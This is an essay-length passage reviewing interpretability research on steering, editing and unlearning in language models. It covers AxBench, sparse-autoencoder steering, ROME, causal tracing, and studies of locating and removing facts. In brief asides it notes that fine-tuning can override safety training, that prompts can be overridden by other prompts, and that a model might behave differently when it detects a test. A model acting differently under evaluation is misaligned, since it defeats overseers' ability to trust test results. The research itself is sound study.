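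They also point to the field's record of explaining networks. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a decision, but a 2020 paper found that they barely changed when different layers of the model were randomized. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern didn't hold when researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers can find several incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

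The point about length is a good reason to doubt that anyone will explain a whole model in a paragraph. But an engineer who wants the model to answer "Astana" needs to understand only one behaviour, and a short explanation of it does not imply that the whole model could be smaller. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends the more ambitious claim that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, but even if that is true, those explanations might be very long. Unusual cases also remain a worry, since an account of how the model normally retrieves capitals might not cover the question about 2020.

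The comparison with meteorology only partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. Forecasters ignore individual molecules, but their equations for pressure, temperature and wind still explain the weather causally, at a coarser level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which identifies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. The method still involves claims about what those patterns represent, so their dispute with mechanistic researchers is partly about which parts of a network to describe.

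Their historical examples also vary in relevance. A saliency map does not describe causal relations among a network's parts, so its failure is weak evidence about circuits. The Chinchilla study is better evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose essay they criticise, also values explanations for purposes other than control, such as scientific insight and decisions that the law requires someone to explain. Those are reasons to study mechanisms, but they don't make a network easier to change.

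### AxBench

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four small language models mention ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. They compared several interpretability methods with steering vectors and, where the model could follow instructions, with prompting. Interventions strong enough to work often made the text less coherent, and at high strengths the models repeated themselves. Every internal method did worse than asking the model to talk about the topic. One sparse autoencoder feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes produced text about beans instead.

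*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger comparison. It tested two layers in each of the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Google models with roughly two and nine billion weights. For each layer, it took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of SAE feature labels. The task was to make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction.

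The methods that needed examples could use 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. Wu and colleagues tried each steering method at 14 strengths, used five instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, and tested that strength on five other instructions.

A language model then judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

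3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency).

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and if any rating is zero, the score is zero. A steering vector that makes the model produce incoherent text about bridges therefore scores zero. The averages over the four layers were as follows.

| Method | What it changes | Mean score | Win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | The text the model receives | 0.894 | 94.5% |
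| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained function | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA | Weights, through small trained additions | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Activations, along the difference between two averages | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one labelled feature | 0.165 | 50.0% |
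| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | Activations, along the main direction of difference between examples | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| Linear probe | Activations, along a classifier's direction | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The result for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning because it learns its intervention from examples of the wanted text. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE scores were nearly the same on both.

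These results favour the third view, since the leading methods did not require explaining what any part of the network represents. Subtracting two averages also beat using a labelled SAE feature, although by a much smaller margin. The results are no better for Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, since LAT, which comes from representation engineering, scored below SAEs. Linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so detecting a concept in the activations gave little control over it.

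However, AxBench does not test complete explanations, because an SAE label leaves out how the rest of the network uses the feature. AxBench took its concepts from SAE labels, which should have favoured SAEs, but Wu and colleagues accept that many of the labels were shallow and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the concepts as often too fine-grained and not organised by subject.

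*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) suggests that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. An engineer has no reason to give up that advantage, but it limits the conclusion, because prompting works only where earlier training has prepared the model to respond to the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, could not use prompting on GPT-2 small because nobody had trained it to follow instructions.

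### Choosing features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that earlier studies steered with the wrong features. A feature's label usually reflects the text that activates it, but a feature can respond to a word without making the model produce it. One feature responded to the word "primary", but it had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Another feature responded to no such clear pattern, but it made the model write fluently about hair.

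Their test for useful features takes three steps:

1. They multiply the feature's direction by the model's final matrix to find the 20 tokens it should make most likely.
2. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature.
3. They measure whether any of those tokens becomes probable, and discard the feature if the effect is too small.

When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench experiment on the larger model, their strictest filter raised SAE steering scores by 86 percent at layer 20, from 0.293 to 0.546, and by 21 percent at layer 31, from 0.387 to 0.470. The filtered scores are about three times the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but part of that difference was present before filtering. The filtered averages cover only the features they kept, so they don't help an engineer whose concept corresponds to a discarded feature. Prompting still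 scored higher, at about 1.07.

This method fits Woodward's account of causes well, because it involves judging a feature by what happens when someone changes it. It also fits the third view, since Arad and colleagues found the useful features by trying them. The label helped them decide which effect to look for, and trying the feature showed whether it produced that effect.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAE steering then scored close to LoRA on AxBench, though still below prompting. Removing the test of a feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference. More accurate descriptions therefore seem to have given them more control, although part of the improvement came from keeping only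 the 50 best matches between features and labels. They describe feature steering as "controlled" damage to the model and doubt its suitability for products.

Later work also finds it difficult to select what to change. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7 percent of features at layer 20 of a nine-billion-weight model did not respond sufficiently at any tested strength, compared with 46 percent at layer 36. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), choosing the location at random lowered average accuracy on reasoning questions from 83.96 to 79.08 percent, although in other experiments edits at random attention heads have worked as well as edits at heads chosen by localization.

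### Steering that copies a prompt

*HyperSteer* (2025) improved steering by training a second network to turn a written instruction into a steering vector. On concepts included in its training, its scores approach those of prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by studying what a prompt does inside a model. They ran the same text with and without an instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore replaced h + αv with

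h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

The strength now depends on the activation h at each token. Training sets the vectors v and w and the number b so that the steered activations match those a successful prompt produces.

When applied at every layer, the method beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, though, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. The method did not consistently beat prompting on a test of formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7 percent of those instructions with a prompt alone, at most 71.9 percent with steering alone, and 93.1 percent with a prompt and a single-layer version of the method together.

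Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments also come close to isolating the value of what they had learned about prompts. Steering that imitated prompts but used the same strength at every token scored 0.783 and 1.053. Letting the strength vary by token added 0.088 and 0.067, or about 11 and 6 percent. This is good evidence that a finding about a model's internals led to a better intervention, but the gain was modest and did not appear in every setting. When they trained the method on the wanted text instead of the activations, varying the strength lowered the smaller model's score from 0.792 to 0.690. They also mention an earlier steering method, developed for a different purpose, whose strength varied by token, so search might have led to the same idea.

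Whether prompting or activation steering works better now depends on the behaviour someone wants to change. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a new steering method. On AxBench, which tests how well a method introduces a topic, it outperforms every other activation method it was compared with, but prompting still does better. The new method beats prompting for all three models on three other tests, which cover truthfulness, personality and emotion.

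### Changes that nobody checked

A model can score well after fine-tuning even if the training changed it in an unwanted way. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on a few questions about Kazakhstan's capital might teach it the right fact, or teach it to say "Astana" whenever Kazakhstan comes up. Both could give the same loss on the training examples, and the gradient does not depend on which one the engineer intended. Heyman and Vandeputte cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning for an ordinary task can accidentally override a model's safety training. They also note that a malicious user can override a prompt with another prompt.

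Evaluations may miss such effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench measures side effects only in fluency and instruction following. A method could score well there and still make the model less accurate on other subjects. Someone who understood the mechanism might know which other behaviours depend on it and therefore what to test, but testing would still be necessary because an incomplete explanation could miss some of those behaviours.

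In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that claims about a model's internal states must rest on studies of its behaviour. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. The model might have something like beliefs, or it might only accept some claims for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept a client's story while preparing a defence. The probe's accuracy on labelled sentences cannot settle which. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with what is at stake, whereas belief should respond to evidence.

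They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied the nervous systems of these fish using signals that covered the whole body. They later watched the fish catch prey and realised that such signals mainly resemble communication, while prey produces much narrower ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

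Friedman and Duede propose testing language models across different prompts, tools, instructions and lengths of conversation. In one study they discuss, researchers asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices changed. An engineer could use this result without knowing what happened inside the models.

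Friedman and Duede argue that explanations depend on behavioural evidence, but they accept that mechanistic research can produce important results. They also concede that a model's behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and mention that a model might behave differently when it detects a test. A correct account of the mechanism would be especially valuable in those situations if it predicted behaviour that nobody had yet observed.

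### What would show that explanations add nothing

Nobody disputes that people can change networks without explaining them. To establish the third view, its defenders must show that explanations add nothing once people have tuned the alternatives properly and given them the same data, computing power and access to the network.

AxBench does not meet this standard and may understate the case for prompting. Wu and colleagues chose among 14 strengths for each steering method but did not tune the prompts in the same way, so a steering method that narrowly beats those prompts might lose to better ones. *RealControlBench* (2026) likewise compares internal methods with a plain instruction describing the wanted behaviour.

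An explanation that doesn't outperform prompting on its own can still help, for instance by improving a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte's results are evidence against the claim that explanations never help, but they don't show how often the help is worth the effort.

Search works least well when nobody can score the result. If a model behaves badly only in situations that developers cannot reproduce, they may have no examples for fine-tuning and no bad answers to penalise. Training guided by internal features is one attempt to supply a training signal in such cases.

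## Whether locating a mechanism shows where to edit it

To change a model's answer about Kazakhstan's capital without retraining all of its weights, an engineer can try to find the weights that store the fact and edit only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this with other facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their edits worked, and many later methods have followed the same two steps. But researchers have since found that edits elsewhere in a model often work just as well. Whether knowing the location helps seems to depend partly on whether the aim is to change the model's answer or to remove the stored fact.

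### Finding a fact by causal tracing

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that measures which activations carry a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". A researcher runs the model in three ways:

1. The researcher runs it normally and saves every activation.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about, and records how far the probability of "Seattle" falls.
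3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the rest of the computation continue.

The tracing effect of that activation is

P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.01 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.41, the effect is 0.40. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is.

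Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the stream vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In another test, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped when the researchers held the later MLP outputs at their noisy values. Doing the same with the attention outputs made no comparable difference.

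"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (Meng et al., 2022) concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. The paper also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

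Meng and colleagues tested this account with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a stored vector v, the value, when it receives a vector k, the key. To make a model answer "Astana", an engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Put 50 short random texts in front of "Kazakhstan", and average the activations of the block's neurons at the last token of the name. The average is the key, k*.
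2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector, v*, that makes "Astana" as likely as possible when the block produces it at that token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Kazakhstan is a".
3. Replace W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*, so the block now returns the new value for Kazakhstan. The matrix C describes how strongly keys from ordinary text point in each direction, and is there to protect other facts. Suppose keys have only two entries, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k* is (1, 1). An unrelated key along the more heavily used direction, (1, 0), receives 20 percent of the change, instead of the 50 percent it would receive without C. But a key along the less used direction, (0, 1), receives 80 percent instead of 50.

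To evaluate ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of false statements that an editing method has to make the model accept, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. For GPT-2 XL, they measured how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, how often it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer | New answer after rewording | Similar subjects unchanged |
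|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limits on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME also worked best on average at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as tracing had suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker evidence. ROME used a penalty and a matrix to protect other knowledge, whereas ordinary fine-tuning used only the new answer, so some of ROME's advantage may come from this protection rather than the location. Even in ROME, tracing only identifies where to edit, and a gradient search finds the new value.

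### Tracing does not predict which edits work

ROME edits every fact at the same layer, chosen by averaging tracing results over many facts. If locating a fact shows where to edit it, edits at that layer should work better for facts that tracing locates there than for facts it locates elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion weights. Tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit.

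They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

(probability after the edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6, its usual layer in this model, and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13, so edits tended to be slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer. The correlation was close to zero in most layers.

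Hase and colleagues also tried to predict each edit's score from the layer and the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. However, little variance was left to explain because ROME succeeded almost everywhere. The 94.7 percent may also largely reflect the contrast between the last layer and the others. But the result held for reworded prompts, effects on similar subjects, another model and dataset, and another way of locating facts.

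Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing is a better guide to changes other than inserting a false fact. They used four editing methods on four more tasks: making the model forget the true answer, making it more confident of the true answer, making it give the answer it had given when noise was added to the subject, and making it give the true answer despite the noise. The choice of layer now explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in the last task, which has little practical use and which they had designed to resemble tracing.

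Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same stream, an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Suppose blocks in layers 16 to 20 add 4 to the score of "Nur-Sultan". If an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 10 to the score of "Astana", the model changes its answer even though the old blocks still add 4 to "Nur-Sultan". Hase and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a model's layers badly damages it.

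Meng and colleagues' account partly predicts this result. If any middle layer can supply the fact, it should matter little which one does. Their account also implies that the last token of the subject is the place to edit, and ROME does work better there on average. A general description of how the model recalls facts may therefore help someone design an editing method, even if tracing an individual fact does not help them apply it.

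Hase and colleagues limit their conclusion to short factual prompts, two models with at most six billion weights, and particular methods for locating and editing. They think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

### Successful edits at random places

Researchers also often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have located the mechanism. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* how this inference can fail. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions.

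They first repeated an earlier experiment. They trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's activations by the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. The model became more truthful, and it improved much less when they did the same at 16 random heads. This result would normally count as good evidence that the 16 selected heads are responsible for truthfulness.

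But the experiment used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. In a head where the probe does badly, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, so the edit may fail because the vector is poor, even if the head is the right place to edit. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location.

To get closer to the best edit, Wang and Veitch trained the edits. At each layer they added a vector b to the outputs of the chosen heads, with a strength that depended on the layer's attention outputs:

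new output = o + (a·o)b,

where o lists the outputs of all the heads in the layer and b is zero for every head outside the chosen set. They trained a and b to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the 16 located heads, the trained edits made the answers about as truthful and informative as training across all the heads did. At 16 random heads, they often worked just as well.

They then sampled 24 heads at random, and 5 of them were each enough on their own. None of the 5 had a highly accurate probe. If the sample was typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each have been enough on their own. The located heads kept a slight advantage when the model only had to rank fixed answers.

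A successful edit is evidence that a mechanism is at the edited location only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed elsewhere. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance of having found the right attention heads, and a trained edit succeeds 95 percent of the time at the right heads and 90 percent of the time at the wrong ones. A success then raises the researcher's confidence to only about 51 percent. If the edit succeeded only 10 percent of the time at the wrong heads, a success would raise it to about 90 percent. This calculation requires testing equally good edits at other locations, which researchers have done in few of the studies that validate an explanation by editing.

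Wang and Veitch studied a single behaviour in a small, now old model, and they judged the edits mainly by whether the answers were truthful and informative. Edits at random heads might still do more damage to unrelated abilities than edits at the localized heads. But one clear example is enough to show that a successful edit does not by itself prove that the mechanism is located where the edit was made.

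### Where a model carries a fact and how it finds one

One reply to these results is that tracing finds where the model carries information during a run, and Hase and colleagues themselves say this need not be the best place to change it. A correct account of how the model computes a fact might be a better guide to editing than a map of where the fact shows up.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this reply using an account in which a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. In the lookup stage, some MLP layers add information about the sport to the vectors at the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, attention heads and other MLP layers use this information to produce an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick out the extraction stage, because its components affect the answer directly. An edit there could change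 the answer in one format but leave the athlete's sport available to other parts of the model.

They found the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by training probes to predict the sport and noting where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. For CounterFact, whose answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that affect the answer directly, then looked for the MLP blocks that influence it through those components.

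They changed the sports the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes by fine-tuning only the chosen components, and also trained on other facts and ordinary text to limit side effects. For comparison, they fine-tuned components identified by causal tracing, random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks and the whole model. The random selections and those from output-based methods had as many weights as the lookup layers.

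The differences were clearest in tests the edits had not been trained for. In a multiple-choice test, only the models with edited lookup layers reliably gave the new sport, and their accuracy exceeded that of the other methods by more than 40 percent. Retraining each model on the original sports of half the athletes recovered as much as 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also found the original sport in the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing almost every time.

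Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about output-based methods, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. In their own work, knowing the order of the stages helped because it showed which edit would leave the old fact in place. This supports a narrower claim than that locating a fact shows where to edit it.

This is better evidence for the value of an explanation than ROME's success, because the comparisons include fine-tuning not guided by an explanation and a random choice of MLP blocks. But the advantage was not uniform. For example, changing every basketball player's sport to golf worked about equally well with most methods. Retraining gave a useful comparison only for the task with 16 or 64 athletes, because forgotten facts were either too easy or too hard to recover in the other tasks. The probe results are also partly circular, because probes had helped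 to choose the lookup layers.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also supports the idea that changing a model's answer can leave the knowledge in place. The study identified vectors in the weights of two language models that encode particular concepts. Existing methods for making a model forget a concept hardly changed the concept's vector and mostly suppressed the model's use of it. Directly deleting the vector removed the associated knowledge and made it harder for attackers to recover.

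### Experiments with a known location

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored, so a failed edit could mean either that location doesn't matter or that researchers got the location wrong. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by putting facts into weights chosen in advance, but their results suggest opposite answers about whether location matters. Both concern unlearning, which means making a trained model lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest.

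In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with one billion and seven billion weights on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights eligible for this training, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tested several methods for removing the details of three groups while keeping those of the other three.

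The researchers scored each method on whether it changed the right weights, with 1 for perfect targeting and 0.5 for chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method scored above 0.515, including AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME. A fourth method, to which the researchers gave the locations of the details, scored 0.915. After unlearning, the share of each forgotten address that a model still reproduced was as follows:

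| Method | How it chooses weights | Share still reproduced |
|---|---|---:|
| AlphaEdit | Edits layers that earlier tracing work suggested | 63.2% |
| MemFlex | Uses gradients to select parts of the model | 36.8% |
| SimNPO | Trains the whole model | 17.7% |
| OracleGrad | Receives the true location | 1.6% |

OracleGrad also preserved the details meant to be kept. When the researchers retrained the models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person, those edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses. This suggests that locating a fact precisely can make forgetting more thorough. But SimNPO, despite its poor targeting, protected phone and driver's licence numbers from the same attack as well as OracleGrad did. OracleGrad also used a different training objective from the other methods, so its more precise targeting may not explain the whole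 difference. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that models trained in the usual way may not confine a fact to so few weights.

Their result also provides little evidence about mechanisms, because the weights were scattered at random and a list of them does not explain how the model gets from a name to an email address. OracleGrad shows what someone could do if they knew exactly which weights to edit, but the better existing methods fell far short of identifying them.

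Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, reached a different result with Qwen2.5-7B. They put each invented fact either into the model's original weights or into LoRA weights, which are small trainable additions. A scoring method identified almost perfectly which set held a fact, with a score of 0.981 on the same kind of scale, where 0.5 is chance. They then trained each set of weights to make the model forget 36 facts and compared the results. Training the set that held the fact worked better in only 17 cases, about what chance would give. Training the LoRA weights worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever the fact was stored.

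The two places differ in more than what they store. LoRA weights may be easier to train for this purpose, and that advantage could hide a smaller benefit from editing the right location. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result. In both studies, some places were better for editing in general, and knowing where a particular fact was stored did not show which ones.

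Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the assumption that finding and modifying particular weights effectively removes unwanted knowledge, and their controlled experiments led them to reject it. Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, report that choosing weights differently gave a better balance between forgetting and accuracy than earlier choices did. The two findings are compatible because certain weights can be good to train even if they don't store the knowledge.

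### Choosing weights by the predicted effect of the edit

If where a model stores information is a poor guide to where to edit it, an engineer can instead estimate the effect of changing each group of weights. Qian and colleagues do this with the same gradient estimate that fine-tuning relies on, but calculate it separately for each group. They compute an Intervention Score by subtracting the predicted harm to behaviour the model should keep from the predicted forgetting, then dividing the result by the predicted change in neutral behaviour. They then train only the groups with the highest scores.

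The best groups of weights depended on the kind of training as well as on the knowledge. Qian and colleagues ranked the groups for two similar training objectives and selected the same number for each. Only about a quarter of the groups selected for one objective were also selected for the other. If the best place to edit depends on the method, a map of where the facts are can't identify that place for every method.

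The full method, which sometimes revises its choice of weights during training, did better in 19 of 20 comparisons with ten other ways of choosing weights, although several differences were tiny. Its advantage over choosing weights at random was among the smallest, at about 0.005 and 0.007 under the two objectives, compared with 0.136 and 0.298 over one well-known method. The results imply that randomly chosen weights were better than those chosen by seven of the other nine methods, including one based on activation patching.

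With a third objective on the LACUNA models, a selection method based on causal effects scored higher than their method on average across the four kinds of personal detail. Most of that advantage came from birth cities, and the ranking on the other three kinds changed when they repeated the experiment with new random seeds. They conclude that location is informative but not enough to decide where to edit.

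The type of behaviour may matter too. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and fact editing often report a large advantage for located weights over random ones, which its own earlier experiments did not find. It suggests that the advantage holds only for knowledge that depends mainly on MLP blocks, and not for skills that depend mainly on attention, whose circuits change drastically during training. This fits the contrast between Guo and colleagues' success with sports facts and Wang and Veitch's results with random attention heads. But it doesn't explain why tracing failed to predict the success of edits in Hase and colleagues' experiments, which also concerned facts in MLP blocks.

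Newer methods also use the results of earlier edits to guide the next one. *HypoLoop* (2026) chooses which weights to edit based on the model's structure and errors, tests the edit, and can choose different weights in the next round. For example, an edit near the output might correct a general bias towards one answer, while an edit farther from the output might help the model distinguish two kinds of question. This process uses some understanding of the network, but relies on testing to determine whether the choice of weights was good.

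### A test that would decide the matter

Guo and colleagues used training to select which individual weights to set to zero. When the selection covered the whole model, most of the selected weights were in the extraction stage. Restricting it to the lookup layers gave more robust results with the same number of weights. The explanation therefore led to a better place to edit than the whole-model search did. The comparison is close to decisive but falls short because the search did not optimize for edits that would survive new question formats or retraining, so nothing in it favored the lookup layers.

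A fair test would compare the explanation with a search that has the same goal. Researchers would take several hundred facts in models they had not used to develop the explanation, and use the explanation to specify in advance which weights to edit for each fact. A search with the same data and computing power would choose the same number of weights, and could test possible edits on rewordings, unrelated questions and retraining. Random weights and ordinary fine-tuning would be further baselines. The researchers would then train the best edit they could in each set of weights and judge the results with questions and attacks that neither method had used.

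If editing the weights chosen from the explanation repeatedly gave longer-lasting changes with less damage than editing weights chosen by the search or at random, the explanation would have shown where to edit. If the search did equally well with the same effort, the engineer would not have needed the explanation to choose the weights. If random weights did equally well, the choice of weights would matter little for that kind of edit.

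## Whether reading an internal state makes it possible to correct the output

When a model completes a sentence with "Nur-Sultan", a probe may detect from its activations that the answer is out of date. Someone who can read this state may still be unable to use it to correct the answer. Engineers in other fields have long treated reading a system's state and changing it as separate problems, and experiments on language models give several reasons to do the same.

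### Observability and controllability

Control theory is the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Its basic model has two equations:

z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cz(k)

Here z(k) is the system's state at step k, a list of n numbers, u(k) is the input the operator applies, and y(k) is what the instruments show. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes how the measurements depend on the state.

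The system is observable if the operator can work out its state from a series of measurements and known inputs. It is controllable if some series of inputs can move it from any state to any other. It is observable exactly when n of the rows of C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent, and controllable exactly when n of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B are. Observability depends only on A and C, and controllability only on A and B, so a system can have either property without the other.

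Suppose a system's state consists of two numbers, and at each step the first halves and the second falls by a fifth. The only instrument measures their sum. If it shows 10 and then 6.5, both numbers must have started at 5, so the system is observable. But if the input affects only the first number, the operator cannot affect the second. If instead the input raises both numbers equally and the instrument measures only the first, the operator can move the system to any state in two steps but can never determine the second number.

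In a transformer, k can stand for the layer and z for the stream vector. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that linear equations approximate each layer well for the activations that normally occur there. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear models describe the layers better in larger language models.

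An engineer with the model's files can read every entry of an activation vector and add any vector to it, so in this sense the activations are both observable and controllable. To correct an answer, the engineer also has to know which activations would produce the correct answer, and a probe supplies only a direction.

Suppose a model flags a patient's message as urgent when a score s exceeds 3, and

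s = 0.1h₁ + h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are two activations. For urgent messages h₁ is about 5, and for others it is about 0, so a probe that reads h₁ is almost always right. On one urgent message h₂ is only 1, which makes the score 1.5, and the model fails to flag it. Pushing h₁ up by 5 raises the score by just 0.5, to 2. The probe's accuracy makes no difference to this result, which depends only on the factor of 0.1. Pushing h₂ up by 2 would have been enough. An engineer who insisted on using h₁ would have to raise it to 20, four times its usual value for urgent messages, where the rest of the network might behave unpredictably.

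Changing the probe's reading is easy by comparison. *LiSeCo* (2024) describes a steering method that moves a probe's score into a chosen range, and its measurements show that the scores end up there. In the example, such a method could set h₁ to any value without making the model flag the message, much as Woodward's experimenter could nail a barometer's needle in place without affecting the weather. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, sets a more useful standard, under which a feature counts as steerable only if changing its value produces the response the model would give if that value were true.

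### Why an accurate probe can be a poor steering vector

A probe's direction can be unsuitable for steering even when the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose true statements raise h₁ by 2 on average and leave h₂ unchanged. Both activations also vary for unrelated reasons, each with a standard deviation of 1, and this variation has a correlation of 0.9. The best linear probe computes h₁ − 0.9h₂, because subtracting most of h₂ cancels much of the unrelated variation in h₁. This increases the separation between true and false statements from 2 standard deviations to about 4.6. But steering along this direction lowers h₂ by 0.9 for every unit it adds to h₁, even though the average h₂ is the same for true and false statements.

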